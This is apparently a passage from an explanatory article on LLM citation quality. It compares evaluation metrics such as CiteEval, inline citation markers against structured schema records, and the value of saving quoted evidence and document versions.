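| AttriScore (strict), using GPT-4o | 0.449 | 0.221 |
| LQAC recall, using GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| CiteEval | 0.731 | 0.668 |

The entailment test used an older model, T5-XXL, which puts it at a disadvantage. But AttriScore did little better with GPT-4o, so a stronger judge alone doesn't explain CiteEval's lead. A bigger problem is that the human annotators worked from the same principles as CiteEval. The correlation therefore shows that GPT-4o can apply this rating scheme fairly well, but not that the scheme matches what ordinary readers need from a citation. A correlation of 0.731 also leaves many individual ratings wrong, so the ratings are more useful for comparing systems or choosing which answers a person should check than for approving a single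 drug dose.

### What an inline citation already gives

Readers can get most of the time savings without a schema, because nearly all the reduction in reading comes from pointing them to the right passage, and an inline marker can do that as well as a JSON record. In the experiments, the two systems that linked numbers to their origins, SymGen and the one by Law and colleagues, both had the model write references inside ordinary prose. These references are better than a bracketed number at the end of a paragraph because each one covers a definite stretch of text. No study here compared inline markers with schema records using the same evidence, but readers couldn't tell them apart if the software displayed both in the same way.

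A program benefits more from a schema, because it has no other reliable way to match citations to claims. Without per-claim records, evaluators have to reconstruct them. In *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark for scientific research agents, a language model turns each cited report into a JSON list of claims with supporting and non-supporting citations. The model is prompted to assume that consecutive sentences can share citations. When only a paper's title is available, it is prompted to count the paper as support if the title looks relevant, although relevance is a poor guide to support. Human annotators face the same uncertainty, since the citation for a sentence may be in an earlier paragraph or in a list at the end, according to the guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026).

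| What someone wants to do | Link after a paragraph | Inline marker with a passage | Schema record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the source exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Go straight to the evidence | No | Yes | Yes, if it has a locator or quotation |
| Know which words the evidence covers | No | Only if the marker shows where the claim starts | Yes, if each record holds one claim |
| Count claims the model admits have no source | No | Only if there is a marker for "no source" | Yes, if the source can be `null` |
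| Compare the cited source with better ones | No | No | Only if the system also stores what it retrieved |

The last row matters for CiteEval, which needs every retrieved passage, including the uncited ones. An attribution object normally leaves those out, so a developer who wants this kind of check has to save them separately.

Keeping the evidence also matters when someone returns to an answer months later. Ozturk and Aydiner point out that a system can cite the right passage in a document that someone later overwrites. Asking the model again may not reproduce the original answer either. They cite an experiment in which one prompt produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs, even with the randomness setting at zero. A saved quotation and document version let the reader check the original answer. A schema can require both fields, though a system that uses inline citations can save the same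 information in a log.
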